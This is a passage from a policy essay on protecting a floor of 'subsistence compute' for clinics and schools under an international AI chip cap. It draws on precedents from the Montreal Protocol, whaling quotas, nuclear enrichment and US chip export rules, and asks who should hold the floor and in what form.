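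A country whose use passed the test could get new CFCs only if it also took every economically feasible step to reduce the use and the resulting emissions, and if existing or recycled stocks were insufficient. For most chemicals, a government had to nominate the use at least nine months before the parties met. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a body of experts that advises the parties, then recommended how much to allow and for how long. The panel also recommended ways to make substitutes available sooner, and in later reports it had to reconsider uses that had already qualified.

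The main exemption was for metered-dose inhalers, which used CFCs to propel medicine into the lungs. Patients had no CFC-free replacements when rich countries phased out CFC aerosols in 1996, according to *Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs* (2016) by APCTT, a United Nations centre for technology transfer in Asia and the Pacific. The European Commission's *Strategy for the phaseout of CFCs in metered dose inhalers* (1998) put CFC use in inhalers at some 10,000 tonnes a year, for around 500 million inhalers. That was about 1 percent of the roughly one million tonnes of CFCs the world had made each year in the late 1980s.

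As substitutes became available, regulators narrowed the exemption drug by drug. The US FDA's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designation (Flunisolide, etc.)* (2010) removed seven essential-use designations because the agency found no substantial technical barrier to making those inhalers without ozone-depleting chemicals. By 2016 more than 98 percent of the CFCs in inhalers were gone, and APCTT expected the rest to disappear that year.

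Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person a year could delay compliance by ten years to meet their "basic domestic needs". They did not have to prove that any use was essential until their own phase-out date, which for CFCs was 2010. Decision IV/25 also specified that production for rich countries' essential uses would be additional to production for poor countries' needs, so it would not reduce poor countries' supply. Since 1990 a Multilateral Fund has paid the extra costs that developing countries incur by complying, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

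The grace period had weaknesses. In the 1990s smugglers took CFCs from countries that could still make them legally and sold them in countries that could not. Some inhaler factories in developing countries were also not ready to switch away from CFCs by 2010. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Final Report on Decision XX/4* (2009) warned that supplies of CFCs pure enough for medicine would be uncertain after 2009. It suggested looking for stockpiles that their owners would otherwise destroy, but gave the highest priority to completing the switch. Most parties nonetheless complied. All 183 that had reported their data by the 2013 meeting were in full compliance, according to UNEP's record of the meeting.

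A compute treaty could copy much of this procedure. A health ministry would nominate its clinical assistant, and experts would check whether decision trees or a smaller model could do the job. The rule about existing stocks would also be useful under a cap on chip production, because the parties could look for idle chips in rich countries before allowing a factory to make more. The smuggling suggests that some protected chips would end up with buyers who pay more. But a chip that runs a clinical assistant can later help train a model, whereas the propellant in an inhaler can cause the harm the Protocol was meant to prevent only through its own small emission.

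### Methyl bromide and market disruption

The parties to the same treaty had much more trouble with methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in the soil before planting crops such as strawberries. In 1997 they adopted a different test for it, under which a use is "critical" if losing the chemical would cause a significant market disruption and the user has no feasible alternative. The country asking for the exemption makes that judgement before the experts review it.

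Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries were supposed to stop most uses of methyl bromide in 2005, but that year the parties let the United States use more than a third of what it had used in 1991. The sociologist Gareau, who compared the phase-outs of methyl bromide and CFCs in a 2010 paper, argues that concern had shifted from the welfare of society to the market performance of particular people. American growers opposed the ban, and the United States sought exemptions to protect its share of the market. Experts disagreed about whether the alternatives worked, and Gareau attributes this disagreement to the experts' links with the industry.

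The looser test did not make the exemption permanent, though. In 2024 the parties recognised "significant reductions" in requests from many countries, according to UNEP, and urged one another to respect the experts' findings. The panel was still reviewing requests in its *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). Repeated review probably helped reduce requests, as did better alternatives, but it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Fumigation of traded goods against pests has a separate exemption with no limit on the amount, so growers have had to reduce their requests while exporters have not had to reduce their use.

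A compute treaty should avoid a test based on market disruption. The garment factory in Dhaka and an advertising agency in New York could both pass it by showing that they would lose orders to a competitor. Companies with the most to lose would also have the most money for consultants to document the disruption. A test based on what happens to workers, patients or pupils would still encourage applicants to exaggerate, but at least they would be exaggerating the effects that should decide the case.

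### Subsistence whaling and the tourists in Greenland

The International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling, which took effect in the 1985–86 season, does not cover aboriginal subsistence whaling. Subsistence whaling takes place in Alaska, Washington State, Chukotka in the Russian Far East, Greenland, and the Caribbean island of Bequia. Paragraph 13 of the 1946 Whaling Convention's Schedule, the treaty's binding list of rules, provides for catch limits "to satisfy aboriginal subsistence need".

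For subsistence whaling, the International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee calculates how many whales hunters can strike without harming the stock, and the government concerned submits a statement of how much its communities need. The member states then vote on the limits. For example, the Commission allowed native people in Alaska and Chukotka to land up to 392 bowhead whales between 2019 and 2025, with no more than 67 strikes in any year, apart from unused strikes carried over from earlier periods. It limits strikes as well as landings because a wounded whale may escape and die.

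The history of minke whaling off West Greenland is close to what Shue wanted for emissions. In the early and mid-1970s, Norwegian boats caught an average of 175 minke whales a year there and Greenlanders caught 225, according to the International Whaling Commission. After 1977 the Norwegians reduced their catch to 75 on the Commission's recommendation, and stopped in 1986. The Greenlanders kept a subsistence quota.

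Trade made the line between subsistence and commercial whaling harder to defend. Greenland's quota is for local consumption, but campaigners found whale meat on the menus of restaurants that served tourists. Opponents used this against Greenland's request for a new quota in 2012, which failed to win the necessary three-quarters of the votes. Greenland then set its own limits for 2013 and 2014. Greenland's defenders answered the criticism by saying that hunters need money for fuel and ammunition, and that many Greenlanders live in towns and buy their whale meat from shops.

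Neither side's evidence settled how much whale meat Greenlanders needed. Selling meat to a tourist does not serve the need behind the quota, but a hunter might use the money to feed a family. Greenlanders had caught an average of 11 fin whales a year under a limit of 19. Critics could take the gap as a sign that Greenland had asked for too much, but hunters may need the unused allowance in years when other whales are scarce or the weather is bad.

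In 2014 the International Whaling Commission approved limits for 2015 to 2018 (*Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, 2014). To improve the evidence, it also asked for standardised statements of need and for data on landings, local consumption and the extent of monetary transactions (*Resolution 2014-1*, 2014). The *Greenland whitepaper on whaling* (2018) sets out Greenland's own case and includes a chapter on the country's need for whale meat.

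Since 2018 the Commission has mostly avoided the question of need. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* allows a limit to continue for another six years if the scientists find it safe, the hunt is unchanged and no country that relies on the stock asks for a change based on need. This gives the recognised communities security but doesn't help others, such as Japan's coastal whaling towns, which asked for a quota for decades without success because most members regarded their whaling as commercial. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

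For compute, the most useful feature of the whaling rules is that they separate safety from need. A country that exaggerates its need cannot endanger the whales as long as the scientists' limit holds. A compute treaty could likewise set a safe total first and let countries argue about shares within it. The tourist dispute also suggests that inspectors should not treat every sale as misuse. Penda Health charges its patients, and a public hospital might sell spare computing time at night to pay for electricity. Automatic renewal would suit a clinic with stable needs, but not a country that is still connecting its clinics, because the country's needs would grow every year.

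### Enrichment and the right to nuclear energy

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV affirms the "inalienable right" of all parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. This right does not depend on need, so a rich country with plenty of coal has the same right as a poor one that lacks electricity.

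Civilian and military uses of enrichment are hard to separate because the same centrifuges can produce both reactor fuel and bomb material. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that easily sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors and to about 90 percent for a bomb. The early steps take the most effort because the machines have to process far more material. If the discarded uranium still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, about three-quarters of the separation work for a bomb is complete when the uranium reaches 4 percent, and more than nine-tenths at 20 percent. A country that makes only reactor fuel therefore has the machines to produce bomb material and has already done most of the separation work.

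Article IV does not mention enrichment. Iran reads the right to peaceful uses as including it, while the United States has argued that the treaty gives no specific right to enrich. Practice does not settle the matter, because Japan and Brazil enrich uranium under inspection, while the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in a 2009 agreement to obtain American nuclear cooperation. Iran can fairly complain that it faces stricter demands than Japan. Its critics can reply that Iran hid an enrichment plant until an opposition group revealed it in 2002, and that other states have reason to trust a state less when it breaks its inspection duties.

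In 2015 Iran and six other countries agreed on numerical limits instead of arguing about the purpose of Iran's enrichment. For 15 years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. Inspectors could measure both, and their reports showed that Iran was keeping to these limits when the United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed them the following year and reached 60 percent enrichment in 2021. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites. The measurable limits had made it clear whether Iran was complying, but they could not keep the parties in the agreement.

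Chips are more like centrifuges than inhalers, because the chips a country uses for its clinics and schools could also train a large model. A treaty that declared a general right to "peaceful compute" would invite the same dispute as Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since a state could train a powerful model and claim it was for tutoring. A safer treaty would list the activities the right covers, such as running approved models and fine-tuning them below a fixed number of FLOP.

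The comparison with uranium enrichment is limited because a modest enrichment plant can produce enough material for a bomb, while a country's compute floor would be tiny next to the clusters that train frontier models. Better algorithms could narrow that difference by letting smaller clusters train equally capable models. Negotiators would then have to protect fewer chips or monitor them more closely, and a country that had built its services around those chips would probably resist both.

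### Small orders in the American chip rules

Of these cases, only the American export rules deal directly with AI chips. One country wrote them for its security, not to share compute fairly. In January 2025, under the outgoing Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with some exceptions.

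Buyers in 18 allied countries and territories faced almost no limits. China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained under strict controls. Everyone else could buy a limited number of chips each year without a licence. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the limit at roughly 1,700 advanced chips and mentioned universities, medical institutions and research organisations among the typical buyers. The rule treated a small order as a sign of a harmless purpose, and did not require the buyer to be a hospital or to need the chips.

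The exemption was generous compared with MIRI's draft, which would leave only 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. In one year, a single ministry could have bought enough chips to meet the estimated floor of 1,200 H100s for 50 million people. Running at 40 percent of their nominal speed, 1,700 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 days. The rule allowed this because it was meant to keep the most advanced training in trusted places, and it expressly left other countries free to develop models short of the frontier.

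Larger orders counted towards a limit of about 50,000 chips per country for 2025 to 2027. A government that signed a security arrangement with the United States could get twice as many, and companies that passed a security review had much larger allowances of their own. India had the same country limit as Iceland, regardless of population. A floor for India's 1.4 billion people would take about 34,000 H100s if requests were short, which is within the limit. With requests of the length Epoch AI measured, it would take about 220,000, more than four times the limit.

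The rule relied on buyers to certify that they had not exceeded their yearly allowance. A group of thirty apparently separate companies could have collected 51,000 chips this way, so the exemption would have needed checks on who owned each buyer. The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so how well the exemption would have worked is unknown. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security objected to the burden on American companies and to the downgrading of dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The withdrawal also removed the small-order exemption, although the complaint about status concerned the ranking of countries.

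The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect in November 2026. The rule covers foreign data centres that let Chinese companies, among others, use American chips remotely. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the older controls did not cover such access because the Bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export.

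The new rule's size threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) notes that linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting work between buildings. The control also applies if a data centre changes its customers after receiving the chips. A compute treaty would need both provisions. Without the second, a protected school service could switch to another use after its chips arrived.

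The rule's summary exempts only one type of use: commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that people see in online shops and on social media. The Bureau exempts them because they "do not pose the same national security threat". The summary gives no similar exemption for hospitals or schools. A Chinese shopping site can therefore rent any number of these chips abroad to recommend shoes, whereas a Chinese company that reads medical scans needs its data centre to have a licence once it uses enough of them. This makes sense for a rule that ranks uses by danger, but Shue would have ranked reading medical scans above recommending shoes.

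The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil and four countries in Southeast Asia, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A Brazilian university that wanted 350 H100s to train a national model might have to wait for a licence that an American-owned company nearby did not need. Under a global cap, poor countries would have good reason to distrust exemptions that one rich state could create or withdraw on its own.

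### What made a line hold

| Exemption | Uses or users | Substitutes | Review | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs for inhalers | A short list of medicines | Arrived over about 20 years | Expert panel, then the parties | Reviewed repeatedly | Ended after substitutes spread |
| Methyl bromide | Many crops and businesses | Disputed | The same panel, with disputes about industry ties | Reviewed repeatedly | Shrank slowly |
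| Subsistence whaling | Communities in four countries | Other food, but perhaps not for the culture | Scientists on safety, governments on need | Six-year periods | Survived the dispute of 2012 |
| Uranium enrichment | Any peaceful user, but disputed | Imported reactor fuel | IAEA inspectors | None in the NPT | Broke down over Iran |
| Small orders of AI chips | Almost any buyer outside embargoed countries | Rented chips and online services | Buyers' own certificates | Yearly allowance | Withdrawn before enforcement |

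Five cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and politics ended two of the arrangements before the line between essential and inessential uses could be tested. Still, the inhaler exemption worked best, and it had a short list of uses, independent experts and regular review. Subsistence whaling shows that an exemption can last without a technical substitute if few people use it and a safe limit applies to all of them. Uranium enrichment shows that skilled inspectors are not enough when the permitted activity gives a state most of the capacity it needs for the forbidden one.

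Compute meets these conditions only partly. A general assistant has too many uses to list, but a treaty could list services instead, starting with monsoon forecasts, tutoring where teachers are scarce and clinical advice where there is no doctor. Independent review would be harder than it was for inhalers, because many of the people who understand the cost of running large models work for companies that sell them. Health workers and teachers could judge whether a service was needed, and engineers without a stake in those companies could calculate how many chips it would require.

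Expiry dates need particular care because a substitute may not be available in time. The exemption for CFCs in inhalers could end because patients could use inhalers with a different propellant. A clinic's allocation of chips could also expire every few years without harm if a smaller model or a better chip could do the same work. Otherwise, the clinic would need an extension before the allocation ran out. The parties to a compute cap would have to decide early enough to prevent a gap, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol tried to do by requiring nominations nine months before a meeting.

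## Who is owed the floor and in what form

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments applied for CFCs on behalf of patients who needed inhalers. It hardly mattered whether governments or patients held the exemption, because a government has few other uses for medical propellant. Governments have many other uses for AI chips, so a treaty that protects a minimum amount of compute would have to settle whether this floor belongs to states or to the people who need it. The treaty would also have to settle whether to supply chips or remote access to a model, since a clinic could use either.

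### Persons or states

India shows how much the choice matters. In 2022–23, about a quarter of its people lived on less than $4.20 a day, the World Bank's poverty line for lower-middle-income countries. Yet the Indian government offers start-ups and researchers more than 38,000 AI chips at subsidised prices.

If the floor belonged to states in proportion to their populations, India would have a claim to about 34,000 H100s, assuming requests are short. Its government could pass all of them to the same start-ups and researchers, and a village clinic that got nothing would have no grounds for complaint under the treaty. Governments have misused protected supplies before. The oil-for-food programme let Iraq sell oil despite United Nations sanctions so that it could buy food and medicine. An inquiry led by Paul Volcker found in 2005 that Saddam Hussein's government had taken about $1.8 billion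 in kickbacks and surcharges.

Restricting the floor to poor states would be a different mistake. Gavi, the international vaccine fund, chooses which countries to support mainly by national income per person, so a poor family can lose support because other people in its country got richer. A compute treaty with a similar rule might exclude India while hundreds of millions of Indians still lacked a doctor.

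If individuals hold the claim, average income no longer matters. The poorest quarter of Indians would need about 8,000 H100s at the same rate of use. A poor pupil in Chicago would also have a claim, but a wealthy family in Mumbai would not. The family has the same vital interest in health as anyone else, but it can see a doctor, which is a reasonable alternative that uses less compute.

*How should human rights be conceived?* (Pogge 1995) supports giving the claim to persons. It argues that a human right to something means that every society, or other relevant social system, ought to be organised so that all its members have secure access to that thing. India would therefore be the first to owe the clinic its compute, since it has the chips, and the United States would owe the pupil's. A global cap is arguably a social system too, because its rules bind nearly everyone. Its member countries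 would have to leave India enough compute and supply what a poorer country such as Malawi could not.

A clinic can't check every patient's income before a nurse consults the AI assistant. Checking would also cost far more than the compute, which came to about four cents per patient at Penda. A treaty could instead supply services that mostly poor people use, and accept that some richer patients would benefit.

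The state would then act as a trustee for its people. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the dilemma for cash payments. If outsiders pay people directly, they decide how to distribute resources inside another country, but if they pay the government, they risk political interference. A trustee arrangement lets the government choose among clinics and schools but not divert the chips to other purposes. If the government diverted them anyway, the treaty's members could supply a hospital network or an aid organisation instead.

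The trustee would have to report where people use the services as well as the national total, because a government could serve millions of people in its cities and still miss most of those with the strongest claim. Dennis and colleagues cite a study of sub-Saharan Africa in which 47 percent of urban residents and 12 percent of rural residents had internet access.

### What a guarantee requires

Before he wrote about emissions, Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that people enjoy a right only if society guarantees them its object against standard threats. Tomalty explains in *The Link between Subsistence and Human Rights* that someone who is in constant danger of assault but has so far escaped it is merely lucky and does not enjoy a right to physical security. Shue required protection only against threats that are "common, or ordinary, and serious but remediable".

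Henry Shue argued for a right to subsistence from the premise that if everyone has a right to one thing, and cannot enjoy it without another, then everyone has a right to the other thing too. Hungry people may be too weak to attend a political meeting, and others can easily coerce them by threatening their food supply. Shue concluded that nobody can fully enjoy any right without secure subsistence. Simon Caney doubts that this holds for every right, since even a very weak person can enjoy equality before the law.

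Compute is not a basic right in this sense, because people can speak, worship and vote without AI. But the same principle can support an indirect claim to compute. If people have a right to basic health care, and a village can't get it without an AI clinical assistant, the villagers have a right to the assistant. They lose that right when a doctor arrives, which fits the definition of subsistence compute.

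The philosopher Onora O'Neill objects that no particular person or institution has the duty to fulfil a universal right to subsistence. Everyone can refrain from taking a poor person's food, but nobody can feed all the hungry, so a hungry person cannot say who has failed in a duty to them. Tomalty finds this persuasive and concludes that Shue's argument does not establish a moral human right to subsistence, though a modified version might support a legal one.

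O'Neill's objection is weaker against a floor under a cap. The states that impose the cap are easy to name, and if they stop a factory from making chips that a clinic would have bought, they have deprived the clinic of those chips. O'Neill accepts duties not to deprive people of what they need. Her objection would be stronger where a clinic would have had no chips even without the cap. A treaty would then have to create the duty by specifying who pays, as the Montreal Protocol did with its Multilateral Fund.

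Another objection concerns the power needed to enforce such a guarantee. Woodward (2002), in *Shue on Basic Rights*, argues that Shue's account implies a duty to establish a world government, whose coercive power would undermine other rights that follow from the same account. A floor would not need a world government, but an AI treaty might create a smaller version of this problem. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows for on-chip mechanisms that would let the Executive Council switch chips off remotely if it cannot verify compliance. The Council could use this power to stop a dangerous training run, but it could also shut down every clinical assistant in a country. The treaty should therefore require the Council to move protected services to other chips before switching off the ones they run on, or as soon as possible afterwards in an emergency.

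### Access that a provider can withdraw

A clinic that uses a foreign company's model has what it needs as long as the company keeps selling access. Whether the clinic has a guarantee depends on whether the company withdrawing that access counts as a standard threat.

People cannot always rely on companies for access to AI. In January 2025, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in seven United Nations member states, and Anthropic did not offer Claude in nine, according to lists that Dennis and colleagues compiled. People in Iran, Syria and Venezuela could use neither. Companies also retire old models and change their prices. States can be just as unreliable. The American exemption for small chip orders, for example, disappeared within four months.

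Withdrawal can also leave people worse off than if they had never had access. Dennis and colleagues warn that this can happen when a country has planned around a benefit and the provider breaks its promise. The benefits office that closed its counters after it got a language model would be in this position if it lost the model.

A company's goodwill therefore cannot meet Shue's standard, even if the company never withdraws. A contract with a long notice period comes closer, but a foreign court may have to enforce it, and a foreign government may forbid the company from honouring it.

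A country need not own everything its clinics depend on, though. Many countries import their vaccines and some import their electricity, and their people can still have reasonable security if there are stocks and other suppliers. The ministry could also guard against the threat to a clinical assistant at low cost by keeping a copy of an adequate open model, testing it every few months and having enough chips ready to run it.

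By the earlier estimate, all the clinics in a country of 50 million people would need only about 40 H100s. Three sites with 16 chips each could serve them, and each site would fall below the limit for unmonitored clusters in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The country would still be wise to declare the sites, because the draft forbids states to split up larger clusters to avoid inspection. With this reserve, a guarantee could include access that a company can withdraw, because patients would not depend on the company continuing to provide it.

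### Chips, access or money

Dennis and colleagues group the ways of sharing AI's benefits into resources, access to AI systems, and money. The main options for a floor are chips located in the country, rented chips, access to a model run abroad, freely available model weights, and cash.

The table applies them to the earlier floor of 1,200 H100s for 50 million people. It assumes each chip rents for $2 an hour, a common price in 2025.

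| Form | Cost | Risk of diversion | What the provider can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on national soil | $36 million, plus building, power and staff | High: the owner can train models or resell the chips | Replacements, and possibly permission to run |
| Rented chips | About $21 million a year | Moderate: the provider can check the type of work | All capacity |
| Model run abroad | $820 million a year at early 2025 prices for a leading model, much less now | Low for training, but users can ask dangerous questions | All access |
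| Open weights | Free to copy, but users need chips | High if the model is dangerous | Nothing that users have already downloaded |
| Money | Any amount | High: the recipient can spend it on anything | The next payment |

The figure for a model run abroad is based on a price that Dennis and colleagues report. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $18 for a million tokens of input and a million of output, which was about 9 percent of average monthly income in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. If the price of a model of the same quality has since fallen 13-fold, the national bill would be about $63 million a year. It could be lower with a small model, or much higher under a cap that made chips scarce.

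A government has the most control over its compute when the chips are in its own country, but less than it might expect. It would still need replacement chips, which the Executive Council could limit. Scher and colleagues mention hardware locks that would let chips keep working only with continuing approval from several states. A country with locked chips could lose its service almost as suddenly as one that rents compute. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues add that owners of small groups of chips might have to move them into larger data centres and use them remotely.

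Rented capacity is easier to adjust as clinics and schools get connected. Dennis and colleagues distinguish cloud services that rent out hardware from those that supply ready-made tools for building applications. Renting hardware suits skilled engineers who want to adapt a model, but most health ministries would probably prefer the tools. States could also pool their money for a shared computing centre, much as European states did for particle physics at CERN.

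A hosted model is the safest form for everyone else, because users never hold the parameters or control the chips. The provider can prevent users from removing the model's safeguards and can refuse dangerous requests. But this form also leaves a country most dependent on the provider and on a reliable internet connection, which about a third of the world's people lack.

Money has the advantage that a ministry can spend it on decision trees or nurses if those would do more good. It might be the best form under a ceiling on training, since chips would remain on sale. But if the supply of chips is fixed, money given to one poor buyer may only help that buyer outbid another. Rich countries also have a weak record as donors. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7 percent of national income. The Export-Import Bank of the United States approved nearly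 $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help foreign buyers pay for American AI technology, enough for about 250 H100s.

For most countries, I expect the best arrangement to be a hosted or rented service at a monitored site, preferably in the region, with open weights and a few chips at home as a reserve. Patients need working services, and the form of supply matters to them only as a means to that. A country with its own engineers and reliable power could reasonably choose chips instead and accept closer inspection.

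### Whether sharing is redundant or risky

One objection to any such arrangement is that poor countries will get AI anyway. Dennis and colleagues note that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that prices keep falling. They add that most people do not need to build their own models to benefit. But Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that current development could exclude billions of people from meaningful access.

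The objection, like the sceptic's case against a floor, is strong under a ceiling on training but weak under a limit on chips, because an open model doesn't help a clinic that cannot buy or rent the hardware to run it.

Sharing could also increase danger by giving more people access to harmful abilities or by encouraging competition. In some economic models that Dennis and colleagues cite, a country that is far behind might stay out of a race to build powerful AI, but join once shared technology gives it a chance of winning. This is a serious objection to sharing frontier models or large clusters, but it has little force against a floor limited to running existing models judged safe, because tutoring pupils with an old model does not bring a country close to the frontier. The remaining risk comes mostly from chips that someone could divert to training, which is another reason to prefer hosted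 services.

### States outside the agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues treats access to AI infrastructure as an inducement to join. It denies chips to states that don't join, citing the safety of its members and "of all life on Earth". A state may leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable every cluster above the 16-chip limit, even if its clinics have never misused a chip.

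If the floor belongs to persons and a patient's claim rests on need, the government cannot cancel that claim by refusing to sign the treaty. The patient does not choose whether the government signs, and in a dictatorship has no say at all.

Inducements of this kind are not unusual. *Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes that the United States share money or monitored access to advanced models to win support for international agreements. Dennis and colleagues compare such a bargain to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. But they warn that powerful states could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread, then offer to relax the restrictions in exchange for concessions.

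The draft has this structure, although its purpose is to prevent a catastrophe. Whether it is an offer or a threat depends on what the other country would have had without the agreement. A country that could never have bought chips loses nothing by declining, but one that was about to buy them for its hospitals loses the purchase. For that second country, the inducement is partly a threat.

The security reply is that a state outside the agreement has refused inspection, so nobody can tell what its chips are doing. Under a floor for every country, North Korea's 26 million people would have a claim to about 600 H100s. At 40 percent of full speed, these could complete a training run at the draft's ceiling in about seven weeks. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so they cannot accept even one exception. An unconditional floor would also give states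 less reason to join, and each state that stayed out would make the agreement less secure for the rest.

This reply is convincing about chips but much less so about a tutoring service that runs in a member state under inspection. If members adopted the draft's optional ban on remote use, they could exempt health and education services that use approved models. Non-members would never receive the chips, and the provider could cut off anyone who misused the services.

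Such an exception would probably weaken the inducement only slightly. A government outside the agreement would still have no chips for its factories, its universities or a national model, and those are likely to matter more to it than a clinical assistant. International sanctions already include similar exceptions. In December 2022 the United Nations Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from the asset freezes it had imposed on governments and armed groups. Under the draft, members using force against a dangerous project are to spare civilians and essential services where practical, so it would be strange for them to protect a hospital during an airstrike but deny it medical advice from AI.

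The exception would not reach everyone. North Korea's government keeps almost all its citizens off the internet, and other states could not force it to let clinics use a foreign service. They could only keep the offer open. Apart from safety requirements, they should not attach conditions to the offer, such as diplomatic support or an exclusive contract with one country's companies, because they would then be using patients as leverage again.

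### What developing countries have asked for

Governments of developing countries have mostly asked for more than a minimum. In April 2025, African states meeting in Kigali called in a declaration for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, with public, private and philanthropic money. In July, the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, said in a statement from Rio de Janeiro that AI governance should centre on digital sovereignty and the right to development, and that the United Nations should lead it.

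In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every member state can take part. This responded to a long-standing complaint that many countries were left out of international AI governance. A UN advisory body had examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them, according to Dennis and colleagues. Only the members of the G7 group of rich countries belonged to all seven.

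Access to computing was also a theme of the India AI Impact Summit, which the Indian government hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, which refers to a charter on spreading basic AI resources more widely. The charter is voluntary, so a clinic could not rely on it if a supplier stopped selling it computing.

At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. Spending all of it on chips at 2025 prices would buy about 96,000 H100s, nearly two-thirds of the estimated floor for all low- and middle-income countries, but would leave nothing for skills or data.

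The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* recommends public AI infrastructure, modelled on India's digital payment system, that would make datasets, models and online access to them widely available. The recommendation came from a workshop of experts rather than from governments, but it suits a floor well because many countries could share one public service instead of each building their own.

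None of these requests was about a cap, so they do not show what these governments would accept in exchange for one, but they suggest that many would object to a floor made up only of hosted services. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) points out that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. A government that has asked for digital sovereignty may not want its schools to depend on either country.

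Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members outside the Executive Council would have little say over the floor. They may recommend amendments, but the Council need not adopt them, and they may attend the review conferences every three years but not vote. The Council could keep its veto over anything that affects safety and still let the countries that receive the floor decide how to divide it and in what form to take it, within limits that inspectors had approved.
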